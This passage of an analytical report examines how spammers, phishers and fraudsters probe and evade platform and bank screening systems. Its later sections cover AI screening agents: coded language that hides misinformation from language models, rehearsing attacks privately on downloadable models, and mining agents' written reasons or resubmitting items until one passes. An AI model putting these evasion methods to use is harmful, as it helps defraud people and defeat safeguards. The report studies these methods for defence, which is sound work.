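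Facebook also let some spam through on purpose. To measure how well a rule worked, it could exempt a small "holdout" group of the affected users and check, for instance, whether they rejected friend requests that a classifier had labelled as unwanted. This probably confused some attackers too, since a test message might have arrived only because its recipient was in the holdout group.

Silent enforcement has the same drawback for honest users as giving false answers to suspected probers. The EU's rules on statements of reasons now limit silent enforcement, except against bulk commercial spam.

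### Making changes expensive

Engineers usually choose a classifier's features by how much they improve its accuracy. Stein and colleagues also considered how hard each one would be for an attacker to change. A slide from a talk that year (Stein 2011, *Protecting the Graph*) read, "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" A spammer can reword a message for free, but needs a proxy or a hijacked computer to send it from a different internet address.

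Signals that are expensive to fake can still lose their value. Facebook's earlier phishing classifiers relied heavily on internet addresses and the distance between successive logins, so attackers bought or built networks to disguise both. Malware on a victim's own computer doesn't need this disguise because it uses the victim's address. Against malware, Facebook got the best results from reports by victims' friends who received the messages it sent.

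Signals that are hard for attackers to change can also be slow to compute. Facebook could update a count of how often a link had appeared in the past hour within 10 to 15 milliseconds. Counting how many different people had posted the link could take up to a day, because the system had to combine all the previous day's posts. The slower count is harder to manipulate, since an attacker needs many accounts to look normal, but it would not have helped in the first eight hours of the phishing attack.

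In *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity* (Gurley and Allen, 2026), a report for the UK regulator Ofcom, people who had worked on safety at large platforms described the signals platforms use to detect scam advertisers, including devices, payment methods, account age, past violations and sudden changes in spending. A scammer can rewrite an advertisement in seconds, but may need a new card and a new device to pass as a new customer.

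### How spammers test email filters

Silent enforcement works poorly for email because anyone can open an account with a large provider, send that account a message and see whether it lands in the inbox or the spam folder. Around 2007, Google researchers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen wrote in *The War Against Spam* that spammers "regularly test if their messages are delivered".

The researchers gave the risk of spammers testing their drafts as a reason not to sort Gmail's spam folder by how spam-like each message was. Sorting would help honest users find misfiled mail, but a spammer could send three drafts to a test account and see from their order which had come closest to passing, even if the filter stopped all three. The researchers had the same concern about including spam scores with messages that people download to other email programs.

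Spammers were already using software to create thousands of accounts, and were paying people to solve the puzzles meant to stop this, or tricking them into it. Google used the "Report Spam" and "Not Spam" buttons to rate senders, so a spammer could also have used these accounts to mark their own messages "Not Spam".

Bursztein (2016) wrote in *In-depth analysis of the lessons we learned while protecting gmail users* that attackers constantly probed Google's systems. One spammer had become skilled at finding small errors in how Gmail's software read messages. The spammer briefly evaded detection by exploiting the @ sign's use in both email addresses and web links.

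Bursztein advised releasing several changes to a filter at once. If Google makes one change and a spammer's messages stop arriving, the spammer knows that change is responsible, but if Google makes five changes, any of 31 combinations of them could be responsible.

The disadvantage is that some fixes have to wait for others. Stein and colleagues preferred to respond quickly, even with an imperfect classifier. Both approaches can make sense. Waiting is dangerous when an attack spreads from victim to victim, as on Facebook, but does less harm when a single spammer is slowly looking for errors.

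Google's staff were well placed to see this testing, but neither account includes how many spammers did it or how much it helped them.

### Guessing at the rules

Ordinary users also change their behaviour to avoid moderation, usually without organised testing. Instagram banned searches for several hashtags that promoted eating disorders and put warnings on others. *#thyghgapp* (2016), a study of 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014, found that people in pro-eating-disorder communities switched to altered spellings of the restricted tags, such as the one in the study's title. By 2018, users were avoiding hashtags and other written clues, according to Flow's *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018).

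Anyone who searched for a banned tag could see that it no longer worked and copy a new spelling from someone else's post. Like the cryptocurrency trades just below $1,000, the new spellings show only that people adapted to a rule they knew about. An organised tester, by contrast, would control many accounts, change one thing at a time and record the results.

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (August 2026) describes a network of more than 500,000 Facebook accounts and pages that posted AI-generated pictures to draw people into a gift-card scam. The posts contained coded strings that Meta believes the network's operators used to track their campaigns, as legitimate marketers do. The operators could have used these codes to compare which posts attracted victims and which ones Facebook removed, though Meta doesn't say they did.

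### The limits of coded language

A message disguised too heavily is useless because its intended readers can't understand it. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock measured this trade-off between evading detection and staying understandable in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), using 20 false statements about COVID-19. They disguised up to five words in each statement, starting with the words that had most influenced a language model's verdict. They then asked seven language models whether each statement was misinformation and, separately, what the original words were.

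The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The numbers come from curves fitted to the data.

| Disguise | Words changed before the model missed half the statements | Words changed before it recovered less than half the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | Less than 1 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Paraphrases | 4.4 | Less than 1 |
| Spellings that sound the same | More than 5 | More than 5 |
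| Swapped characters, such as 3 for e | More than 5 | More than 5 |

Simple respellings hardly worked. Even with five words altered by swapping characters, the model still caught more than 80% of the statements. Code words worked best, and the other six models missed half the statements with only 1.7 to 2.7 code words. But a single code word usually stopped GPT-4o-mini from recovering the original statement.

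The readers in this experiment were also language models. People who share a code may understand it easily, so scammers writing to strangers probably face a harsher trade-off than members of a close community. Some statements may also have passed because the code words changed their meaning. If a code word turns a false claim about masks into nonsense, the model is right not to call it misinformation.

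In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) tested the detection of coded language on 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts labelled by two people. Coded language appeared in 45% of the posts, a high share because the researchers deliberately included many with likely code words. Three recent language models classified 83% to 84% of the posts correctly when given a detailed list of the ways people disguise words. Two older kinds of classifier reached 68% on terms absent from their training data.

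Judging by its scores, the best model found about 77% of the coded posts and wrongly flagged about 10% of the others. If only 1% of a platform's posts were coded, more than nine in ten of the posts it flagged would be ordinary ones. Coded language also doesn't necessarily break any rules, so a platform could use this kind of detector to choose posts for closer inspection, but not to remove them.

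### What a new account costs

The number of tests a spammer can afford depends partly on the price of replacing accounts. Many platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive these codes for customers who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (December 2025) introduced an index of what these sellers charge. The averages below cover the year to July 2025.

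| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Japan and Australia are expensive because SIM cards cost more there and buyers have to show photo identification. Prices also vary by platform, with worldwide averages of 8 cents for Meta, 10 cents for Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok and $1.02 for WhatsApp. One SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms, so sellers spread its cost over many customers, as the operators of private malware scanners do.

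Some purchases fail, mainly because many platforms recognise and block the virtual phone numbers that some sellers use instead of physical SIM cards. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If both sellers charged 26 cents per attempt and gave no refunds, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and 29 cents from the second.

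The 12 accounts estimated earlier for a quiet attack on an image detector would cost about a dollar at 8 cents each. If Facebook closed each account after five violations, a flagged probe would cost less than 2 cents. A flagged post may cost thousands of times as much as one that passes and still cost too little to discourage a scammer who expects to take $100 from a victim.

Besides passing the phone check, the scammer needs internet addresses and devices that the platform hasn't linked to earlier accounts. Even then, a new account has no history or friends. Stein and colleagues found that attackers protected stolen accounts much more carefully than fake ones, because people trust messages from their friends. A sensible attacker would therefore run tests on fake accounts and save the stolen ones for the real campaign.

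Trusted accounts cost more. According to DomainTools' *SecuritySnack*, one website offers Google advertising accounts for £5 to €300, promising buyers "high trust".

The index should help show whether new laws make fake accounts more expensive. In April 2025 the UK became the first country in Europe to ban the SIM farms that supply them. A lasting rise in British prices relative to other countries would suggest the ban was working.

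### How many flags before a ban

A scammer who buys advertisements also needs to know how long an account will last. Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain that the advertiser was committing fraud, according to internal documents that Reuters described in November 2025, in an article reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*.

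If those estimates were accurate, 90 of every 100 advertisers rated 90% likely to be fraudulent would be scammers, and all 100 could keep their accounts. Banning all 100 would also shut out ten honest businesses, which is a concern particularly for small companies. Gurley and Allen interviewed practitioners who described honest businesses that platforms had flagged because one person managing the account had been involved in fraud elsewhere.

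Instead of banning suspected scammers who fell below the 95% threshold, Meta made them bid more to win its automated auction for ad space. Meta told Reuters that tests in the months after this change showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower advertising revenue.

A higher price could also serve as feedback. An advertiser who pays more for the same audience after changing an ad might guess that the new version looks more suspicious to the platform. But prices also depend on what competitors bid, so the advertiser would need many comparisons to be sure.

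According to the documents, Meta had to flag a small advertiser for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before blocking it. If a replacement account cost $10 (a hypothetical price), eight flags would cost the advertiser $1.25 each. Some of the biggest spenders could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked.

Some scams didn't have to evade the classifier, because they broke no written rule. Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff concluded that only 23% violated its policies. The rest included advertisements for fake concert tickets and jobs.

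Meta was also wasting user reports, which Stein and colleagues had considered one of Facebook's two main advantages over attackers. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users were filing about 100,000 valid reports a week about scammers who had messaged them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. A Canadian air force recruiter estimated that Meta received more than 100 reports about her hacked account before taking it offline. By then, scammers had used it to defraud at least five of her military colleagues.

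Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the documents gave "a selective view" of the company's work. He said user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% over 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025.

Meta has an interest in making its defences look good, and neither figure shows how many scams remained. Removals can rise because a platform catches a larger share of scams or because scammers post more of them. Reports can fall because users have given up reporting. Gurley and Allen's interviewees recommended checking random samples of the advertisements people see, which would give a better estimate. The leaked documents are useful because Meta's staff wrote them for internal use, but Reuters chose which parts to publish, and Meta may have changed its thresholds since.

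### Accounts stored in advance

Meta said in its August 2026 report that it had disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, created mostly in Pakistan. Most were dormant. Meta believes someone used software to create them in bursts and was storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy.

Account age is a useful signal because fake accounts rarely last long. An old account is expensive to get immediately, but a scammer who can wait can let new accounts age at little cost. Verifying 575,000 accounts at 8 cents each would cost $46,000. A scammer who had stockpiled these accounts could immediately replace a blocked one with another that was already months old and continue testing.

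Dormant accounts are also hard to detect, because most classifiers look for suspicious behaviour and these accounts do almost nothing. Meta found them partly through their names, which software seemed to have generated in combinations that native Hindi speakers would be very unlikely to choose. Now that Meta has described this signal, the next supplier can easily avoid it by using a list of real names.

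Meta thinks one group probably created the accounts to supply another, though it couldn't rule out a single operator. It removed the accounts before they had done much, so it had to infer their purpose from how they were made. Meta didn't name any buyers or describe any scams that used the accounts.

### Where scammers go after a crackdown

"Disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them," Meta wrote in the same report. The report described signs that scam operations were appearing in new countries after police action against compounds in Southeast Asia. It also said a Russian influence campaign had split into several smaller ones after years of pressure. These are examples rather than measurements, and they may suit Meta because they suggest that no platform could solve the problem alone.

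Scammers can also change their methods without leaving a platform. Meta says its detection systems helped to reduce user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. As those systems improved, scammers began to pose as doctors, soldiers and financial advisers instead. The 80% figure probably overstates the reduction in scams, because reports about those celebrities would have fallen even if every scammer had switched to impersonating less famous people.

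Scammers also compare platforms, much as launderers compare banks. Gurley and Allen's interviewees said that bad actors constantly test platforms to find the easiest one to abuse, so a platform can protect itself by being harder to abuse than its competitors. In April 2025, Meta staff reviewed online communities where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that scams were easier to advertise on Meta's platforms than on Google's, according to Reuters.

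Meta's experience with advertisers in China shows that enforcement can reduce scams and other banned advertising while it lasts. Reuters reported in a second article, in December 2025, that Meta had created a special team to deal with these advertisers. In the second half of 2024, the share of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue that came from scams and other banned content fell from 19% to 9%. Meta then disbanded the team and again allowed new Chinese advertising agencies onto its platforms. By the middle of 2025, the share was back to about 16%.

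Meta said it had always meant the team to be temporary and had blocked or removed 46 million advertisements from its Chinese partners over 18 months. Reuters attributed much of the rise to new agencies, so it may not have come from the return of advertisers Meta had removed.

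## Surveys and incident studies of how real attackers work

Records of spammers and scammers testing platforms show trial and error, but nothing like the boundary searches that researchers run in laboratories. Many professionals who defend screening systems doubt that criminals run such searches. At a July 2022 seminar on the security of machine learning, some attendees from industry repeatedly said that "real attackers guess". *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson et al., 2023) developed that remark into an argument.

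A gradient shows how much a small change to each feature would raise or lower a model's score, so an attacker can use it to find the changes that help most. Calculating one exactly requires access to the model's internals. HopSkipJump and similar attacks estimate the best direction from outside, which takes many probes. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that criminals pick the cheapest method that works, usually a simple trick. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples, the research term for inputs altered to fool a model.

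### Phishing pages that a commercial detector did not block

The researchers then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data, so the phishers may not have been trying to fool the detector.

The researchers looked closely at 100 of the remaining pages, and two of the researchers tried to infer how each page had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the results.

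| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Four others, including background patterns and a disguised "Log in" | 3 to 10 each |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. None of the tricks requires mathematics, and Apruzzese and colleagues point out that phishers have known them for decades.

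These pages may not have beaten all of the company's defences. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a commercial detector of this kind works. It compares each page with the websites of well-known brands, blocks pages it is confident are imitations, and passes those with low scores. Pages in between go into a queue for analysts, but users can open them in the meantime.

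Selecting pages from the middle of the range leaves out any that the detector scored low enough to call harmless. A phisher who had rehearsed thoroughly on a surrogate model might produce such pages. But an attacker who followed the boundary using only block-or-pass answers would probably stop just below the blocking threshold, and those pages should be in the queue. If pages like these made up 3% of the pages the researchers sampled from, a random sample of 100 would miss them all only 5% of the time. At 1%, it would miss them all 37% of the time.

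A harder problem is that a screenshot shows only the finished page, not the attempts that led to it. A blurry logo could be a phisher's first guess, or the tenth version after the detector blocked nine others. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this on their conference poster, where they call the proof a "probatio diabolica", a legal term for something almost impossible to prove, and conclude that they cannot prove it yet.

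Low-effort tricks can also put off victims. Yuan and colleagues showed web pages to 470 people, who spotted real phishing pages from the set of 100 more easily than ordinary phishing pages. Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people without telling them the study was about phishing, and found that some pages fooled almost everyone and others hardly anyone. A phisher who searched more carefully for a small change might therefore keep more victims, though the gain matters little to someone who can send another million messages.

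Some phishers use cloaking, in which a website hides its phishing page from automated visitors. If it works, the screener never sees the page, so the phisher doesn't need to know how it would have scored. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied messages that got past every security layer at five companies over ten months, and had to build a tool to deal with cloaking. The study covers only messages that employees recognised and reported, so it probably misses the most convincing ones.

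### Why criminals might not bother with mathematics

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past detectors they could not see inside, using as few probes as possible. The winners used 320 probes and the third-placed team used 608. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Of the leading teams, the third-placed team was the first to submit its solution and the winners were the last, so an attacker in a hurry might well prefer the third-placed team's method even though it took nearly twice as many probes.

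Academic papers rarely address this trade-off. The researchers found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave any cost in money, and none counted the attacker's working time.

Real screeners are also harder to probe than laboratory models. Facebook's spam detector, another of the paper's case studies, has four layers. The outer layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many probes, and few events reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. The verdict combines several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. Other screeners never show outsiders a verdict. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes this point about software that detects intruders on a company's network, and argues that most defences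 against gradient attacks there use a lot of resources and achieve little.

### What practitioners say they have seen

Surveys of people who build and protect models partly support the doubters. For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), Microsoft researchers interviewed staff at 28 organisations, including ten cybersecurity firms and two banks. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with targeted phishing emails and ordinary malware. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models.

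In a survey by Siva Kumar and colleagues, ten organisations said poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, six said theft of the model and only two said adversarial examples. The published counts add up to 29, which is more than the number of organisations surveyed, so at least one is wrong. The researchers thought the fear of poisoning might come partly from Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users taught to post offensive messages.

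In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners and asked whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Some had experienced evasion or poisoning, but the researchers concluded that such incidents were less common than ordinary security problems, such as break-ins and stolen computing power. Participants also worried more about these ordinary problems.

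A smaller study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), found that 5 of 12 participants had come across security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. These are weaknesses that someone could exploit, not necessarily attacks that took place. With only 12 participants, the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 72%.

These surveys are a poor guide to how often criminals probe screening systems, because most of the participants did not run such systems. Only 5% of Grosse and colleagues' participants, or about seven people, worked in finance or insurance, and about 15 worked in IT security. Few people want to attack a hospital model that reads X-rays, for example. Participants who considered an attack irrelevant often said it could not work in their setting. They may be right, but the same attack could still work against a bank's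 fraud team.

The survey could also have overstated the problem. Nine people declined to take part because they knew too little about the subject, had not encountered it or thought it irrelevant to their field.

### Would a few hundred flags alert the defender?

In their review *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that realistic defences would notice most laboratory attacks in progress. They complain that researchers demand near-perfect defences but let attackers send unlimited probes. They credit Debenedetti and colleagues with reducing flagged probes to a few hundred, but say that even this would be plenty to alert a defender.

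They did not test that figure on a working system, where detection would depend on whether the defender can link the probes. The bank in the opening example stops about 10,100 payments a day, nearly all of them honest. If an attacker spread 300 flagged probes over many cards, they would add 3% to the day's total if sent in one day, but only 0.1% to the month's total if sent over a month. The same 300 flags from one device would be obvious. The defender also has to act on what it sees, and leaked documents suggest that Meta was slow to do so with its biggest advertisers.

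Eykholt and colleagues tested how quickly a simple stateful defence, Blacklight with a memory of only the last 50 pictures, detects an attack on small photographs. It caught 76 of 100 Square attacks, after 17 probes on average, and the other 24 succeeded before it detected them. Attackers nearly always succeeded if they sent enough unrelated pictures between bursts of probes to push the earlier probes out of the memory. The researchers argue that this takes time and money, and that an attacker who misjudges the size of the memory will set off an alarm.

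They also reviewed four cases from ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems that the US research organisation MITRE maintains:

- **Clearview AI.** Researchers found that a badly configured server at this face-recognition company exposed its code and passwords, which an attacker could have used to download its models.
- **Proofpoint.** This email security company included its model's scores in the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers sent many emails, trained a surrogate on the scores and used it to evade the real model.
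- **Kaspersky.** The antivirus company's own researchers trained a surrogate on the answers of its malware detector and evaded it in the same way.
- **A Chinese tax system.** In 2018 two fraudsters used photographs and face-swapping software to fool a face-recognition check, then issued fake tax invoices through a shell company.

In the last three cases the attackers could submit as many inputs as they wanted. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that companies should monitor and limit probing rather than rely on the model alone. The Proofpoint case shows that copying a commercial screener is feasible. But only the tax fraud was the work of criminals, and Eykholt and colleagues describe it as closer to brute force than to a mathematical search.

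### Why successful probing may leave no record

One reason to question the doubters is that defenders can see so little. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that most security engineers could not detect or respond to attacks on their models, so some who reported none may have missed them. Rehearsing on a surrogate leaves no trace at the real screener, and a probe that passes looks like ordinary activity.

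Firms also have little reason to publish what they do find. Much of what the public knows about weak controls at TD Bank and Meta came from a prosecution and a leak. Grosse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had previously published an estimate of machine-learning security incidents not covered by the media. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), there is a large academic literature on attacks against AI agents but relatively few documented incidents.

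Missing records make the absence of sophisticated probing from the incident databases weaker evidence that it is rare, but they don't show that it is common. The evidence of probing comes from other sources, which show that malware authors paid for private scanners to test their files and that card thieves test stolen cards in enormous numbers.

Like those criminals, an attacker running an automated search doesn't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file, keeps the version that does best and repeats the process. Even if real attackers never compute gradients, they could still search systematically in this way.

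### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the dispute is about what "probing" means. The broad sense includes simple trial and error, but the doubters mostly mean a mathematical search for the boundary.

| What the attacker does | Probing in the broad sense? | A mathematical search? | Evidence that criminals do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a familiar trick and ignores the result | No | No | Plausible for many phishing pages, but hard to confirm |
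| Changes the item by hand after each result | Yes | No | Strong for malware, and Google's staff describe it for spam |
| Has software test many items automatically | Yes | Not usually | Strong for stolen cards and malware |
| Estimates the boundary's direction or trains a surrogate | Yes | Yes | Little or none, although researchers have done it to commercial products |

Both sides could accept the two middle rows. A phisher who blurs a logo because the last version was blocked has probed the detector without computing anything. The contest teams did the same with their hundreds of attempts.

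The factual disagreement is about the other two rows. Nobody knows how many phishers ignore the result and how many learn from it, or whether a few skilled groups run mathematical searches that defenders never notice. The answers affect which defences are worth buying. A stateful defence that looks for hundreds of nearly identical items could miss a phisher who crops the page, then removes the logo, then rewrites the company's name. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because those attackers are more common.

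A company with a phishing detector could investigate this in its own records by grouping successive pages by the same phisher, much as Graziano and colleagues grouped versions of malware, and comparing the time of each change with the time of each block. The phisher was probably learning from the detector if the changes regularly came soon after a block, and probably guessing if they came at the same rate whether or not the detector had blocked anything.

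## What a probe costs and reveals when the screener is an AI agent

When a detector blocks a phishing page, the phisher usually learns only that this version failed. An AI screening agent also writes down its reasons, and a prober who saw them could better choose what to change next. But an agent can look at more evidence than a fixed classifier, and some of it is hard to fake.

### What the agents may decide

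Banks already use agents to investigate alerts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says its agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The claim doesn't cover who makes the final decision.

*Castellum.AI Cuts AML Alert Review by 83%* (Cross, 2026) reports a larger claim by Castellum.AI, which sells compliance software. The company says its agent, Arbiter, resolves up to 95% of alerts from checks against sanctions lists, lists of politicians and officials, and negative news. Arbiter works within risk thresholds set by the bank and leaves cases that need judgment to analysts. Neither company's figures measure how often its agents were right.

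Other designs give the agent less power. Chernakov and colleagues built an adverse-media agent that leaves the decision about each customer to a person, and Hsu and colleagues sketched an agent that is not allowed to close cases.

If an AI agent closes alerts by itself, a prober may see the result within minutes, and that result depends only on the agent. If an analyst has to approve the closure, the result comes later and is harder to interpret because it also depends on the analyst.

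An agent that reviews alerts receives only the cases that an earlier rule or model has flagged. TD Bank's system did not monitor 92% of the bank's transactions, so an agent reviewing its alerts would have seen none of those transactions.

### What a reason gives away

A precise enough explanation reveals the whole model. In the earlier example of a linear screener, each $100 cut from a payment lowered its risk score by 2 points, and each day of waiting lowered it by 3. An explanation that gave the gradient would show a thief both numbers at once. Because the screener is linear, these numbers are the same for every payment, so the thief would need only one explanation.

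*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) measured how much gradients help someone copy an image classifier. Copying the simplest model took one probe with a gradient, compared with 784 using the model's ordinary answers. A more complex model for recognising handwritten digits took 10 probes instead of 1,000 to copy with 95% accuracy. For two larger models, gradients reduced the number of probes only about tenfold. Smoothing the gradients, which makes them easier for people to read, did not slow the copying.

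Customers don't normally receive gradients. They are more likely to be told in writing that a payment was unusually large and went to a new recipient, which identifies two features but not their weights. In *CUTPURSE*, Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of how much this helps an adversary. They copied five kinds of model on six datasets, none of which involved fraud, using explanations from SHAP and LIME, two common tools that rank the features that most influenced a decision.

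The rankings were of little use for choosing which features to change next. When the researchers ignored them and chose features at random, the copies agreed with the original model just as often on average. Using the rankings raised agreement in some cases and lowered it in others, by up to 10 or 15 percentage points.

LIME also returns cut-off values, such as "amount above $340", which raised agreement by 7 points on average and by 41 in the best case. LIME takes these cut-offs from a set of example data, not from the model's thresholds. By default, they are the values that divide that data into quarters, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them without querying the service. In the best case, 17 examples were enough to match almost the whole gain. The service's cut-offs were clearly better, by about 5 points, only when the attacker's examples left out most of the categories.

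These results concern copying a model, and every attacker in the test could see the model's probability scores. A thief who sees no scores and wants to get one payment through would probably gain more from learning which feature to change, but the experiment did not test this.

An explanation of what would have changed the decision is much more revealing. If a bank told a customer that a $6,000 payment would have gone through at $5,120, one probe would reveal the secret limit that binary search takes ten probes to find. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) showed that an attacker can use such explanations to build a copy of a decision tree, or of a model that combines many trees, that matches the original's answer on every input. These models include random forests, which were among the hardest to evade in the fraud experiments described earlier. Magara and colleagues point out that the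 method needs a service that finds the smallest change that would alter the decision within any range the attacker specifies, and that real services rarely offer this.

Attackers can also get reasons indirectly. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. Some of the attacks used intercepted or stolen reports written for someone else. The review found that no type of explanation was always unsafe. The risk depended on what the explanation contained, how the attacker got it and what the attacker already knew.

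Leaks by staff matter most for money laundering, where the bank must keep its suspicions from the customer but its staff can read the file. If an AI agent had been screening deposits at TD Bank, the employees who took bribes could have passed on its written reasons as easily as they opened accounts. The launderers would have learned far more from a paragraph explaining which deposits looked suspicious than from a score.

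Hiding an agent's reasons removes only some of the information a prober could use, because the prober can guess those reasons. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), one language model guesses why a screener labelled a text message as spam, perhaps because it contains "free offer", and a second model uses that guess to rewrite the message.

Demand for explanations may grow anyway. Cross reports that the EU AI Act's explainability requirements for high-risk systems take effect in December 2027. Chernakov and colleagues note that the Act does not explicitly list adverse-media screening, so it is unclear whether the requirements will cover all of these agents.

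### Rehearsing on a public model

Anyone can rent or download the language model inside many AI agents, whereas a card thief cannot buy a bank's fraud model. Chernakov and colleagues published their agent's code and questions, and tested it with three commercial models available to any paying customer. If a bank used this agent unchanged, a launderer could run it privately and read the score and the reasons without appearing in the bank's records.

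A gang could choose who should open an account by privately running each member's name through the agent and picking the one with the lowest score. The terrorist group that Chakrabarti and Strauss describe uses test flights in much the same way, but unlike the private search, those flights expose each member to airport staff.

Some people might pass the screener without probing it first. People on financial regulators' watchlists had average scores of only 0.17 to 0.18 in the tests, so at most 36% of them could have scored 0.5 or more. A bank with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore pass most of this group, though a low score may be correct for someone with a minor fine.

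A real bank would probably change the questions, set its own threshold and add customer records that the launderer cannot see, which would make the rehearsal less accurate. A rough copy can still be useful, as it was for the simulated thief in Carminati and colleagues' study. Nobody in these studies tested this against a bank's AI agent, so the danger is an inference from older kinds of model.

A company that rents out a model might notice someone using it to rehearse an attack, but it has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy. Banks have a good reason to choose downloadable models, because customer data then stays on the bank's own computers. However, attackers can download the same model and rehearse on it privately.

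If many banks use one model, they may also share its mistakes, which would make an attacker's first success rarer but much more valuable. Suppose a forged document has a 2% chance of fooling any one screener. If ten banks use unrelated screeners, the document has an 18% chance of fooling at least one, but it will almost never fool all ten. If they all use the same model and it always gives the same answer, the chance of fooling at least one falls to 2%, but a document that fools one bank will fool all ten.

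It is less clear how far different language models already share weaknesses. In Fillies and colleagues' test, a few code words hid half the false statements from each of seven models, which suggests that switching models would not always help.

### When a second try gets a different answer

A fixed classifier gives the same input the same score until someone retrains it or the sender's history changes. An agent may search different records on a second attempt, find different web pages or generate a different answer, so a sender might get a rejected item accepted by resubmitting it unchanged.

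Suppose a bad post has a 2% chance of passing each time, and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of 50 tries passes is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

About 49 of the 50 tries would be flagged. If a platform closes an account after seven flags, those flags would use up seven accounts. Phone verification for a Meta account costs 8 cents on average, so verifying all seven would cost 56 cents. A spammer who stopped at the first success would need only four or five accounts on average.

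In every row below, the average bad post has a 2% chance of passing a single review. That figure is invented, and the result depends heavily on why the screener sometimes passes a bad post and how it handles repeated submissions.

| What happens on a retry | Chance of at least one pass in 50 tries |
|---|---|
| Every try has a new 2% chance | 64% |
| One post in ten is borderline and passes 20% of the time; the others never pass | 10% |
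| One post in 50 always passes; the others never do | 2% |
| Every try has a new 2% chance, but the platform blocks all the sender's linked accounts after seven flags | 13% |
| Every try has a new 2% chance, but two out of three separate reviews must pass the post | 6% |
| The platform saves its first answer and repeats it | 2% |

In the second and third rows, the answers are correlated, so most of a screener's errors fall on particular posts and resubmitting any other post does not help.

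The fourth row is the strongest argument for linking accounts. The spammer still has seven accounts, but if they all share a device, the platform can treat them as one sender and stop the attempt after seven tries. To get back to 64%, the spammer would need seven sets of devices, internet addresses and payment details with no visible connection between them.

Requiring two out of three reviews to agree would also help honest users. If one review wrongly stops 1% of honest posts, and the errors are independent, this rule would reduce that to 0.03%. But three runs of one model are likely to make many of the same mistakes. With the borderline posts in the second row, the extra reviews would slow the spammer down, but the spammer's chance after 50 tries would still be 10%.

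Repeating the first answer is the easiest fix, but it also repeats wrong answers to honest customers. They would need another way to challenge the decision, such as an appeal to a person.

A sender who can change the item can benefit from repeated attempts even if the screener always gives the same answer to the same item. Fifty posts that differ enough for their chances of passing to be independent would again give a 64% chance that at least one passes. Retrying an identical item therefore matters most when the sender can't change what the screener is checking, such as a sanctioned person's name.

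### Checking facts and connecting cases

An agent can look up whether the claims in a message are true or whether someone has seen the scam before. Chan and Chan (2026), in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection*, gave ChatGPT-4 a library of confirmed scam messages to consult. This cut its false alarm rate from 17.2% to 3.5% and the share of scams it missed from 7.3% to 5.8%.

The improvement would still leave 35,000 false alarms in every million honest messages. The scam messages in the test were also artificial, and nobody rewrote them after seeing them fail. Some of the library's sample messages are identical except for a closing phrase such as "No reply". Real scammers vary their messages more, and a new scam won't be in the library until someone has confirmed it. Chan and Chan say testing against new tactics would need more data on how real scams change.

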